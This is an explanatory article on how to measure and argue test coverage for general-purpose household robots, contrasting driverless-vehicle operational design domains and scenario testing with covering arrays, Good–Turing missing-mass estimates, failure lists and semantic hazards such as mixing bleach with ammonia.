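# Test coverage for robots without a bounded operational design domain

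## How vehicles are tested within declared conditions, and how general-purpose robots differ

An operational design domain (ODD) is the declared set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. The term comes from driverless vehicles, where most safety testing starts from the ODD. A developer lists the roads, speeds, hours and weather the vehicle is designed for, works out what can happen under those conditions, and tests the vehicle in a selection of those situations. A general-purpose robot takes free-form instructions and attempts many kinds of task in many settings, such as folding laundry in one house and scrubbing a bath in the next. Its developers do not know in advance which rooms it will enter or what its users will ask for. There is disagreement about whether the vehicle methods can work for such a robot.

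### What a developer declares

BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition of an ODD from SAE International's J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation. An ODD is the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Those conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent.

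The same vocabulary defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human standing by to take over, but it drives only inside its ODD. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) lists a driverless ride-hailing service within a fixed area as one example of Level 4. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* adds the example of a vehicle that drives only in a defined area, in daylight, and at 25 miles per hour or less.

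The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), sorts declared operating conditions into three groups: scenery (roads, junctions, lane markings), environmental conditions (weather, dust, light, data connection) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Limits have to be measurable. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, the developer writes "less than 2.5 mm an hour". One limit may depend on another. For example, a vehicle may be limited to 70 km/h on a dry road and 40 km/h in rain. A developer who declares a whole zone also declares everything in it, except what the declaration expressly excludes.

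The complete ODD of a small driverless-taxi service might include all public streets except motorways within a mapped boundary, from sunrise to sunset, when rain is below 2.5 mm an hour and there is no snow. It might limit speed to 25 mph on dry roads and 15 mph on wet ones. While driving, the taxi compares current conditions with these limits. If it is about to leave the ODD, it must switch to something safer, such as pulling over and parking.

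ISO concedes that in all practical cases an ODD will leave out some of what occurs in the area where the vehicle drives. Declaring one still gives testers a boundary to work from.

### From the declaration to a test

A scenario describes a test situation, including its starting conditions and course of events. Unlike the ODD, it specifies what happens. If the ODD includes pedestrian crossings, for example, a scenario might have somebody step onto one. In scenario-based testing, engineers derive a set of scenarios from the ODD, run the system through them, and score each run against a criterion fixed beforehand.

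Engineers usually write a scenario in three stages. They start with a functional scenario, which describes the situation in words, such as a car and a pedestrian approaching a crossing that has no traffic lights. To turn it into a logical scenario, they choose the quantities that matter and give each a range. For the crossing, these might be the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the distance between them when the pedestrian steps out, the rainfall and the light. They can run a test only once they have a concrete scenario, which fixes one value for each quantity (24 mph, a brisk walk, 18 metres, no rain, low sun).

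The ODD sets the ranges. Rainfall in the taxi's logical scenarios goes up to 2.5 mm an hour because that is the declared limit, but ISO also calls for tests at the boundary and beyond it, such as checking that the system does not start in conditions outside its ODD. Even with bounded ranges, a one-sentence description of a crossing produces 100,000 concrete scenarios if it involves five quantities with ten values each.

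That growth is the main reason testing has moved into simulation. The German research project PEGASUS combined simulation with test tracks and road driving, and built a database of scenarios. Its successor VVM, which Bosch and BMW coordinated, applied the approach to city traffic and extended it from testing to the whole development process. *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting procedure. For a chosen ODD, engineers write functional scenarios and derive from them a minimum set of logical "core" scenarios, which should together represent the ODD without overlapping. They look for hazards in these scenarios, design the vehicle's behaviour to address them, and then test against the same set. Most runs take place in simulation, first with software alone and later with real components connected to the simulator. A few runs on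 proving grounds and public roads then confirm the simulated results.

In the last step, engineers check the core scenarios against recordings of real traffic. Anything in the recordings that fits none of the scenarios shows a gap in the set.

Galbas and colleagues write that they have a formal proof that the method can generate a "sufficiently complete" model of the ODD. The claim depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently" complete, and the check for this is empirical, in that validation should turn up no new, unknown scenario. Their document is a project's account of its own method, and it lists applying the safety case to concrete ODDs as future work. It is good evidence of how the industry intends to argue for safety, but weaker evidence that the argument succeeds for any particular city.

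Each run also needs a pass criterion. At the crossing, the criterion could be that the car stops, or that it slows enough to keep a stated distance from the pedestrian. VVM adds a second standard for the vehicle as a whole. Engineers estimate its overall risk and compare it with a level that regulators and the public would accept.

### Where test results enter a safety case

Passed tests do not by themselves show that a vehicle is safe enough to release. That conclusion must be argued from the tests, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that ends "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case always concerns a particular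 job in a particular place.

The University of York guidance covers all kinds of autonomous systems, including cars and robots. Its model argument starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life, then splits this into one claim about operation inside the declared conditions and another about operation outside them. To support the first claim, the developer identifies the hazardous scenarios, sets safety requirements to address them, and shows that the system meets each requirement. For every requirement that is verified by testing, the developer must show that the system passed, that there were enough tests, and that the tests were trustworthy, which includes showing that the test rig was close enough to the real machine.

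Whether the system passed is easy to establish, and trustworthiness is a matter of good engineering practice. The number and choice of tests cause the trouble, since "enough" means enough for the declared conditions. Hawkins and colleagues want to see test cases for each requirement, for the features of the operating domain and combinations of them, for the operating scenarios, and for rare events with grave consequences. They also say plainly that nobody can test exhaustively, and that justifying whatever coverage a developer does reach is "a major challenge". (Test coverage, the share of some stated set of situations that the tests have exercised, has several competing measures.)

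Hawkins and colleagues offer formal verification as one way to address the problem of test coverage. Engineers prove mathematically that a model of the system always has a given property. The proof covers every case in the model, but it applies to the real machine only as far as the model resembles it. They advise using formal verification with caution and together with testing.

Cars have a coverage problem even within an ODD. An ordinary city street produces more scenarios than anyone can write down, according to Hawkins and colleagues, and any scenario within the declared conditions that the developer failed to identify may be dangerous and have no safeguard. The safety case for a driverless taxi depends on leaving few such scenarios unidentified, but an engineer can at least specify the range of conditions in which they would occur.

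### A robot that takes instructions

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose robots "generalist robots". It defines them as robots that take in a task instruction, typically in ordinary language, along with readings from cameras, touch sensors and joint sensors, and produce actions that change the physical world.

A general-purpose robot usually runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives images and an instruction and produces commands for the robot's motors. Developers commonly start with a model already trained on text and pictures from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. They do not program separate routines for wiping, pouring and carrying, so a tester has no list of routines to work through.

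Most working robots are very different. More than five million industrial robots now operate in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), and the typical one is an arm that repeats a single task. It might weld the same seams on one model of car door all day, while a fixture holds each door in the same position and a fence keeps people out. The engineers who install it can test the exact motion it will make for the next several years.

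Sinha and colleagues give the example of a home robot told to "clean the kitchen". The instruction does not specify which surfaces to clean, or which cloth or bottle to use. It also does not say that the robot must not mix bleach with ammonia, which people take for granted because the mixture gives off toxic gas. The robot could mix them by lifting, tilting and setting down a bottle gently and without collisions, and so pass a test for excessive force or for contact with a person. This is a semantic hazard, a danger that depends on what objects and actions mean, and not only on position, speed or force. Another of their examples is a blanket left on a space heater.

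A driverless car has one job, driving, which J3016 breaks into six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. These parts are the same for every vehicle and every trip, so ISO 34503 can sort an ODD into scenery, environment and moving things without a heading for the task. Even at Level 5, where ISO describes the ODD as "unlimited", a vehicle that may go anywhere still only drives. With a general-purpose robot, both the place and the task are open, and the user gives it the task after testing is over.

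Developers can declare operating conditions for robots with a narrow job. Hawkins and colleagues describe a robot that delivers small packages around an office and leaves the loading to people. Its developer can list corridors, doors and staff, and soon learns to list translucent doors separately because some sensors cannot detect them. The developer of a general-purpose robot could write "private homes" as the operating domain and "household tasks" as the job. Under ISO's rule for zones, that declaration would include every staircase, gas hob, sleeping dog and unlabelled bottle in every home, so a tester would have very little idea where to begin.

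Such robots are only starting to reach customers. In October 2026, 1X was selling NEO, a household humanoid guided by a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset, for $20,000 (Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). Robot.com has launched a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes (Popa, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*, 2026). The logistics company GXO plans to bring up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics &amp; Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

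The dispute about test coverage is over whether scenario tests can ever cover enough of the situations a general-purpose robot will meet to support a safety case for it and, if they cannot, what else could. It concerns physical harm in ordinary use, when the owner means well and nothing has broken. Attacks and deliberate misuse raise separate problems.

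## What test coverage can mean

A developer who reports 95% test coverage for a home robot could mean any of four things. The robot may have run 95 of the 100 scenarios on the developer's list. The tests may have included 95% of the possible pairings of conditions, such as a wet floor with dim light. They may have included the kinds of task that make up 95% of what owners will ask for, or they may have provoked 95% of the failures anyone could think of. The same tests on the same robot can score very differently on these measures, and a high score supports a different conclusion on each.

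### Covering a list of scenarios

The easiest coverage measure to apply is a count of the scenarios on a list that the robot has handled. A full score shows that the robot coped, at least once, with every situation its developer thought to include. A developer can also raise the score by shortening the list, so the score's value as evidence depends on how the developer chose the scenarios.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo compiled such a list for its driverless taxis in San Francisco and Phoenix. The tests cover emergencies that somebody else starts, such as a driver running a red light. Engineers combined types of road user, road features and manoeuvres, then removed combinations that the ODD excludes or that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two cars approaching from opposite directions and both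 turning right. They compared the remaining combinations with US crash databases and recordings of ordinary driving.

Waymo already had a list of test scenarios for the suburbs of Phoenix, so the engineers also looked for what would be new in a dense city. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so the engineers staged scenes on a test track in which somebody breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. The final list had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. In each group, the software had to do at least as well on both collisions and serious injuries as a computer model of a sober driver who is watching the road. It met this standard in all 35 groups.

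Each scenario on the list stands for many others. When a car pulls out of a driveway in front of the taxi, for example, the engineers assume it makes no difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. Kusano and colleagues estimate that testing every possible appearance of every object would make the set hundreds to thousands of times larger. The claim that 13,000 scenarios cover the ODD therefore depends partly on the assumption that the omitted differences do not matter. Waymo supports this assumption with separate tests of how well the car recognises different kinds of road user.

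The engineers also checked the list for gaps. Before the driverless service began, test drivers sat behind the wheel and took over when they were worried. Waymo then simulated what the car would have done if they hadn't. Engineers reviewed 419 simulated collisions initiated by another road user and found that 106 of them (25%) matched nothing on the list. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the list didn't include.

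Kusano and colleagues correctly conclude that the list already covered most of what happened on the road, and they added scenarios for the rest. But the list missed a quarter of the difficult cases, which is a lot for a company with a bounded ODD, national crash statistics and more than ten years of road testing. That figure doesn't directly measure how often something new comes up on an ordinary trip.

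Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, so the results cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Kusano and colleagues say they did not intend to produce one. They want the list to represent the skills the car needs, and they leave assessing overall risk to other methods, such as replaying recorded driving with new software.

Nuro, another developer of driverless vehicles, also measures scenario coverage against its ODD. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) reports that Nuro fills some gaps with synthetic scenes generated from plain-language descriptions. This makes gaps easier to fill once somebody has noticed them.

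### Covering combinations of factors

Suppose an engineer describes a kitchen by 20 factors, such as the floor type, the lighting, what is on the hob and who else is in the room, and allows five values for each. That gives 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible kitchens. At ten minutes a test, one robot would need about 1.8 billion years to try them all.

Most failures do not depend on all 20 factors, so tests can find them without covering every combination. If a wet floor and a heavy pan are enough to make the robot slip, any test that combines them can expose the problem, whatever the other 18 factors are. There are 190 ways to choose two factors, and each choice has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750 value pairs. Each test covers 190 of them, so in principle 25 tests might be enough to cover every pair.

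A set of tests has k-way coverage if every combination of values of any k factors appears in at least one test. Pairwise testing is the case where k is 2. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array, and many papers look for the smallest possible arrays. Pairwise coverage of five-valued factors takes at least 25 tests, because any two factors have 25 combinations of values. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) gives a construction that achieves this minimum for up to six factors. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019) reports that seven factors need 29 tests, so 20 factors need at least 29.

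Forty-five tests are certainly enough for the kitchen, and it is easy to construct them:

- Arrange the 20 factors in a grid of four rows and five columns. Number the rows and columns from 0, and label each factor's values 0 to 4.
- For the first 25 tests, let a and b each run from 0 to 4. Give every factor in row r the remainder when a + rb is divided by 5. Any two factors in different rows now go through all 25 pairs of values. Two factors in the same row always match, so they go through the five pairs of equal values.
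- For the other 20 tests, let a run from 0 to 4 and b from 1 to 4. Give every factor in column c the remainder when a + cb is divided by 5. Two factors in the same row are in different columns, so they now go through the 20 pairs of unequal values.

At ten minutes each, the 45 tests take seven and a half hours.

Covering combinations of more factors at once takes more tests, but the number stays manageable. *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists arrays that cover every combination of any four factors when each factor has six values. For 20 factors the array has 6,015 tests, or about 42 days of ten-minute runs. For 38 factors it has 8,357. The extra 18 factors multiply the number of possible kitchens by about 100 trillion but add only 2,342 tests. The size of the space is therefore a poor argument against coverage on its own. Someone must first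 name the factors and values, though, and whether anyone can do that for a robot that may enter any home is a separate question.

Pairwise tests can miss any failure that needs three or more conditions. Any three factors in the kitchen have 125 combinations of values, and 45 tests can include at most 45 of them, so they leave out at least 80. For example, a robot might pour an ammonia-based cleaner into a bucket only when the bucket has bleach left in it, the ammonia cleaner is the nearest bottle, and the instruction is to mop the floor. The 45 tests might include each pair of these conditions but never all three together.

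How much this matters depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a real failure. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that single values caused roughly 40% of the failures in a web server and combinations of two values caused another 30%. Pairwise testing could have missed the remaining 30% or so. In the applications they had studied, the most conditions any fault needed was six. One or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more, a pattern NIST calls the interaction rule. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary of six studies, puts the maximum at four to six conditions but says the evidence is "certainly not conclusive".

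This evidence comes from conventional software, where a programmer's mistake often takes effect only when a few "if" conditions are met. A robot's neural network instead computes each movement from the whole camera image at once, so there is much less reason to expect its failures to depend on only a few nameable conditions. The network may also succeed nine times in ten under identical conditions, and a covering array may include a given combination only once, so the test can miss the failure. Passing tests with full 4-way coverage would be good evidence that no simple combination of conditions makes the robot fail every time. It would be weaker evidence about a failure that occurs only occasionally, or one that depends on a distinction the engineer never drew, such as between a clean wet floor and a soapy one.

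Even within a declared ODD, developers may not be able to test every combination they would like. In a project that ended in April 2024, SwRI, a research institute in Texas, listed the test variables for an automated passenger shuttle and an off-road military vehicle. In some cases these produced hundreds of thousands of possible scenarios. SwRI scored each scenario on how often it occurs, how bad a failure would be and how hard the test is to run. Choosing tests at random kept coverage high but made little use of the scores. The researchers preferred a mixed method that gives up some coverage to run more of the high-priority tests.

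### Generating tasks as well as kitchens

The 20 factors mostly describe the room. Tests for a general-purpose robot also have to vary the task, and many combinations of room and task make no sense. *Validating Generalist Robots with Situation Calculus and STL Falsification* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extends k-way coverage to rooms and tasks together and uses the method to test a robot controller made by NVIDIA.

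Li and colleagues' introductory example has four objects (a piece of bread, a plate, a microwave and a table) and four operations (putting one thing in or on another, opening a door, closing it, and turning an appliance on). They model it in situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change a world. The model records facts that never change, such as that the microwave has a door, and facts that the robot can change, such as where the bread is. For each operation, the model specifies what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. For example, the robot can turn on the microwave only if the door is shut, everything inside can safely be heated, and at least one thing inside needs heating. They keep the sets of objects, operations and facts finite so that a computer can go through all the possibilities.

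A small grammar then builds tasks out of operations, using connecting words such as "then" and "if". For each task, a program works backwards from the last step to find the minimum starting conditions under which the robot can finish. "Open the microwave, then close it" is possible whenever the microwave starts shut and is not running. "Open the microwave, then open the microwave" is never possible, because the microwave is already open after the first step. The program discards tasks that are impossible from every starting state and pairs each remaining task with starting states that make it possible.

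The result is a set of test configurations, each made up of a room and a task. The program selects a smaller set of these with the desired k-way coverage. It ignores combinations that break the rules of the model, such as a cupboard inside an apple. Li and colleagues extended the example to eight objects and counted what the method produced. In the table, depth is the maximum number of grammar steps used to build a task.

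| Count | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the grammar allows | 27 | 63 | 583 | 4,279 |
| Tasks that are possible | 25 | 25 | 277 | 345 |
| All configurations | 25 | 25 | 523 | 773 |
| Configurations needed for 1-way coverage | 9 | 9 | 23 | 26 |
| Configurations needed for 2-way coverage | 25 | 25 | 171 | 224 |
| Configurations needed for 3-way coverage | 25 | 25 | 407 | 637 |

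At depth 10, only 8.1% of the tasks the grammar allows are possible. Covering arrays save much less work here than in the 20-factor kitchen, where 45 tests replaced 95 trillion. A set with 3-way coverage needs 637 of the 773 configurations, so the developer might as well run all 773.

The program scores the tests automatically against the model's predictions of what should be true after each operation. It translates these predictions into conditions on measurements in a simulator. For example, a door might count as open when its angle is more than 80 degrees, and one object might count as resting on another when their surfaces are within a centimetre. The pass criterion is a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating conditions on measurements over time. It requires the robot to reach each predicted state in the right order and within a time limit. The formula also gives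 the margin by which the robot passed or failed, with a negative number meaning failure. A search program varies the details that the model leaves open, such as exact starting positions, to try to make the margin negative.

Li and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's controller for humanoid robots, in a simulated kitchen. They judged the technology to be at an early stage and kept to depth 4, where tasks are very simple, but they tested all 25 configurations, with up to five search attempts at each. GR00T failed in 22 configurations, all in a single round of the search, and had no recorded failures in the other three. In one illustrated failure, the robot was told to put an apple in a drawer but failed to pick it up. In another, it could not open a microwave.

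This is good evidence that GR00T N1.5 could not reliably do simple kitchen jobs in that simulator. The three passes are weak evidence of reliability, since five attempts would often miss a failure that occurs one time in ten. None of the results measures safety very directly. If the robot leaves the apple on the table, it has failed its task without harming anyone, which is a safe non-completion. The formula checks only whether the robot reaches certain states, so a robot that puts the apple in the drawer could pass even if its arm swung through the place where somebody would be standing.

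Li and colleagues claim only "relative completeness", meaning completeness relative to the objects, operations and facts in the model, the tasks that the grammar can build within the chosen depth, and the chosen value of k. At depth 4, the tests covered every configuration within those limits, but only a sample of the exact positions. A glass bottle or a toddler would be outside the claim unless somebody added it to the model.

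Discarding impossible tasks saves effort, but it also excludes things that people ask real robots to do. In the model, a robot cannot turn on a microwave with a metal fork in it, because a fork cannot safely be heated, so the program would never generate that test. A real robot can press the button, and a safety tester would want to test for that semantic hazard. The method could be changed to generate forbidden combinations, but the pass criterion would then have to specify what the robot should do instead.

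### Covering what users ask for

A developer needs the usage profile to know how often the robot will meet something outside the tests, because a list or a covering array doesn't show this. The usage profile is the probability distribution of the tasks and situations that a deployed robot meets. If wiping a table makes up 8% of all requests, testing that type of request covers 8% of the usage profile. Testing a request that nobody makes adds nothing to this coverage.

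Developers do not know the usage profile in advance, but they can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next situation is of a type not yet seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on this problem while trying to break Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. They estimated the missing mass by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a fleet of robots has logged 10,000 tasks and 1,200 task types appear only once, the chance that the next task is of a new type is about 12%.

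If the tasks in the log are independent draws from the same usage profile, the share of tasks whose type appears exactly once is a fair estimate of the chance that the next task will be of a new type. This is because any task in the log was equally likely to arrive last, and the last task would have been new only if no other task in the log was of the same type.

The algebra gives the same answer. If a type has probability p and the log contains n tasks, the chance that the type appears exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types seen once, and dividing by n leaves the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that a type is absent from n − 1 tasks, (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, multiplied by the chance that it comes next, p. The sum is therefore the expected missing mass after n − 1 tasks. It exceeds the expected missing mass after all n tasks by at most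 1/n, which is 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 tasks.

The estimate from a single log can still be too high or too low. According to *NOVA* (2026), the typical error is on the order of one over the square root of the number of observations, which is roughly one percentage point for 10,000 tasks. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the estimate to decide when to release software and describe it as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of runs. A regulator who wanted a real upper bound would have to add a margin for error.

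The estimate has a good record in software testing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares a tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species she has not yet caught. The tester is a fuzzer, a program that feeds automatically generated inputs to other software. Böhme ran one on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the ecologists' estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the runs got longer.

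Applying this to robots takes more care, because somebody has to decide what counts as a type. In Böhme's work, types are called species, and the choice of analysis defines them. For example, two inputs might belong to the same species if they make the program follow the same path. Household tasks have no such natural boundary. Suppose the log of 10,000 tasks contains only 40 different verbs, and each appears many times. If types are verbs, no type appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. If a type is the exact arrangement of everything in the room, no two tasks are alike, so the estimate is 100%. The 12% figure comes from a definition between these two, and it is only as meaningful as that definition. A useful definition would put two situations in the same type only if passing a test in one is good evidence of passing in the other.

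The source of the log also matters. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a common bug, for a fuzzer, is one it often triggers, which may have nothing to do with how people use the program. Likewise, a log of tasks invented by a developer's staff gives the missing mass for tasks that staff invent. Ten thousand tasks from ten households are also a poor substitute for 10,000 independent draws, because the same kitchens and habits recur. The estimate could then be close to zero even though an eleventh household would bring much that is new.

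Vehicle developers have a rougher version of the same idea. Galbas and colleagues require that validation turn up no unknown scenario, which tests whether the missing mass is close to zero. In its review of 419 simulated collisions, Waymo took a fresh sample and found that 25% fell outside the list. That is a direct estimate of missing mass, but only for collisions of that kind.

Even a very small missing mass can account for most of the harm. Suppose that 1% of tasks are of types the developer has never seen, and that the robot causes a serious injury once in 10 million tasks of familiar types and once in 1,000 tasks of unfamiliar types. In every 10 million tasks overall, the familiar types then cause about one injury and the unfamiliar types cause 100. The developer has covered 99% of the usage profile but only about 1% of the harm. These numbers are invented, but there is some reason to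 expect a pattern like this, because a robot has had the least practice in rare situations.

One response is to count only the types that matter, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* does by restricting the estimate to "interesting" items. If 30 of the 1,200 types seen once were hazardous, the chance that the next task is of a new hazardous type would be about 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. This is closer to what a safety case needs, but it assumes that whoever reads the log can recognise a hazardous type even when nothing went wrong. The estimate's error is also a problem for probabilities this small. A type that comes up once in a million tasks will probably not appear in a log of 10,000, so the estimate could be zero even if a hazardous type exists.

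### Covering the ways a robot can fail

A developer can also measure coverage against a list of failures. For example, a robot might drop what it is carrying, grip a person's hand too hard, mistake one liquid for another or leave a hob on. Tests cover the list if they provoke each failure, or come close enough to show that something prevents it. This measure is practical for a robot with open-ended tasks because a single item, such as "spills hot liquid", includes endless possible spills. A developer can work on preventing them without knowing what the liquid will be or where the robot will spill it.

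Full coverage of the list shows that the developer has an answer to every failure somebody foresaw. It doesn't measure how often those failures happen or account for kinds of failure that nobody foresaw. Waymo uses this approach alongside its scenarios. Kusano and colleagues leave broken sensors out of the collision tests because other work, including hazard analysis, deals with them. When nothing on a robot is broken, semantic hazards are the hard part. A list of physical mishaps (collisions, drops, falls) could look complete without including any semantic hazards.

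Missing mass offers a partial check on whether the list is complete, if the types are kinds of failure instead of kinds of task. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas do this for software by counting the bugs that users have reported exactly once. What the estimate measures depends on the total that this count is divided by. Suppose 10,000 logged tasks produced 200 failures, and 30 kinds of failure occurred only once. Dividing 30 by the 200 failures gives a 15% chance that the next failure is of a new kind, while dividing by the 10,000 tasks gives a 0.3% chance that the next task brings a new kind of failure. They describe their result as the share of users who will meet an undiscovered bug, but every observation in their simulation is an encounter with some bug, so it corresponds to the 15%. To get a figure for all users, a developer also has to count those who met no bugs.

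One failure can also hide others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, because users cannot run into anything behind it until somebody fixes it. They argue that the hidden bugs cannot affect more users than reach the door, and they treat each estimate as valid only for the software as it stood at the time. GR00T's failure to open a microwave is this kind of bug. Until the robot can open the microwave, testers cannot find out whether it would put a fork inside. Once NVIDIA fixes the problem, the robot will be able to fail in new ways that the old count of failures does not include.

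## The argument that scenarios cannot cover a general-purpose robot

Every way of measuring coverage starts with something that a person has written down, such as a list of scenarios, a set of factors or a definition of a task type. Several robotics researchers doubt that anyone can write these down for a general-purpose robot. Put together, their doubts make an argument with three premises:

1. A coverage figure means something only relative to declared conditions, and nobody can score a test without a criterion of correct behaviour.
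2. Nobody can declare the conditions or the criterion for a general-purpose robot in advance.
3. Good results in tested situations do not justify claims about untested ones.

If all three are true, scenario tests cannot by themselves support the claim that a general-purpose robot is sufficiently safe.

This is a reconstruction. The premises come from three papers, none of which draws the conclusion.

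Li and colleagues explain most clearly why testers need declared conditions and a criterion, and why general-purpose robots lack them. Driving, they write, has a well-defined operational design domain and fixed criteria for correct behaviour, such as reaching the destination without a collision. A general-purpose robot must handle arbitrary tasks, each with its own environment and definition of success. They think older testing methods do not suit such robots. Their own method, which generates kitchen tasks, replaces the missing declared conditions with a finite vocabulary of objects and operations.

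Sinha and colleagues add that it is infeasible to list all the common-sense constraints a home robot should respect, and that no training pipeline will cover every situation the robot meets. The second claim is about training, but much the same reasoning applies to tests. Even so, they want the safety case for a general-purpose robot to "rely heavily on evaluation", including simulations and trials on real robots.

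The premise about untested situations draws most heavily on *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* by Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026). They point out that passing a safety check shows only that a robot's action satisfied one representation of a safety requirement, on the evidence the robot had at the time. Their position paper reports no experiments, and they too call for more testing, in simulators and in a purpose-built arena.

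The premise that coverage is relative is clearly true, since a score of 95% can mean four different things. The need for a criterion is nearly as clear, since a recording of a robot wiping a worktop with a floor cloth cannot be marked as a pass or a fail until somebody decides whether floor cloths are acceptable.

The premise about untested situations is too strong if taken literally, because a robot that has safely carried 500 mugs across a kitchen will probably carry the next one safely too. The argument requires only a weaker premise, that anyone who extends a test result to an untested situation needs a reason to think it resembles the tested ones in the ways that matter. Waymo's engineers relied on such a reason when they used one driveway scenario to represent roads of different widths. Experiments in unfamiliar homes help to show how often developers of household robots can do the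 same.

Most of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone can declare the conditions and the criterion. A developer can always declare "household tasks in private homes", so the premise must mean that nobody can do so in enough detail to derive tests and score the results.

### Five senses of "unbounded"

People who call a robot's work unbounded may mean that it involves too many combinations to test, that users can ask for anything, that each task has its own success criterion, that safety depends on earlier events, or that conditions keep changing. These are different problems, and two examples help show which ones make a declaration difficult.

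Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that has handled lamps and glassware before and now has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot keeps its arm well clear of the pitcher as it lifts the lamp, but the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher over the edge. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a kitchen-cleaning robot that mixes bleach with ammonia.

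The number of combinations is the least serious of the five problems. A tester who already describes the room by 20 factors could add another for the cord, with values such as "hanging free" and "caught round a handle". If the task is also a factor, pairwise tests will include a robot moving a lamp with a caught cord. Tsai and colleagues propose a similar test that varies only the route of the cord and keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same. A house with 40 cleaning products has 780 possible pairs, and a chemist could pick out the dangerous ones. Both kinds of test are easy to construct once somebody has thought of the hazard.

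Open-ended instructions are harder to deal with. Owners may make requests that no developer foresaw, and some may not even make sense. Li and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to put bread on a plate if it detects no bread. But the lamp and bleach examples don't depend on strange requests, since "move the lamp" and "clean the kitchen" would be on any developer's list. These requests don't specify the path, the tools or the order of the steps, so a developer who has listed them still hasn't listed what the robot might do to carry them out.

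Using a separate criterion for each task causes trouble mainly when that criterion is task success. Moving the lamp succeeds if the lamp ends up on the other table, even if the pitcher is broken. Cleaning the kitchen succeeds if the surfaces are clean, even if the room is full of toxic gas. For collisions and excessive force, engineers can require the robot to stay out of a defined set of unsafe physical states, whatever the task. Sinha and colleagues say that this approach often fails for semantic hazards, because nobody knows how to define states by what things mean as well as where they are. The same action can also be right or wrong depending on context. In one of their examples, turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

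Two scenes can look identical but call for different behaviour because of what happened earlier. If the robot disinfected the bath this morning, the mop bucket may still have bleach in it, and a test that starts with a clean bucket will miss the danger of adding ammonia. Tsai and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted before it can rinse the cloth properly. Once the cloth is folded, nobody can see whether paint remains. They recommend tests that continue from the state the previous task left, as well as tests that start afresh.

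In principle, a tester can write history into a scenario as a starting condition. "Bucket contains bleach" is as easy to write down as "floor is wet". But the tester has to know that the bleach matters, and the robot needs some way to find out it is there. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot with no sense of smell cannot tell that milk has gone off before serving it. Such a robot could not smell bleach either.

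Conditions also change after testing ends. The owner buys a new cleaning product, a baby learns to crawl, or the developer updates the robot's software. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, say that robots which keep learning after release challenge existing methods of safety testing, because the robot in the home then differs somewhat from the one that passed the tests. But a developer can update a declaration and repeat the tests, so coverage can still be defined, although maintaining it takes repeated work. Change also has little to do with the danger from the lamp, which would have been just as great ten years ago.

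In both examples, the objects and the request are ordinary. A developer could easily list lamps, cords, pitchers, bleach and ammonia. It is harder to list the relationships that make ordinary things dangerous, such as a cord that joins two objects which look separate, or a residue that reacts with the next liquid. This difficulty supports the premise better than the variety of homes and tasks does. A developer might thoroughly test lamps, glassware and the instruction to move a lamp, and still have no test in which one object drags another.

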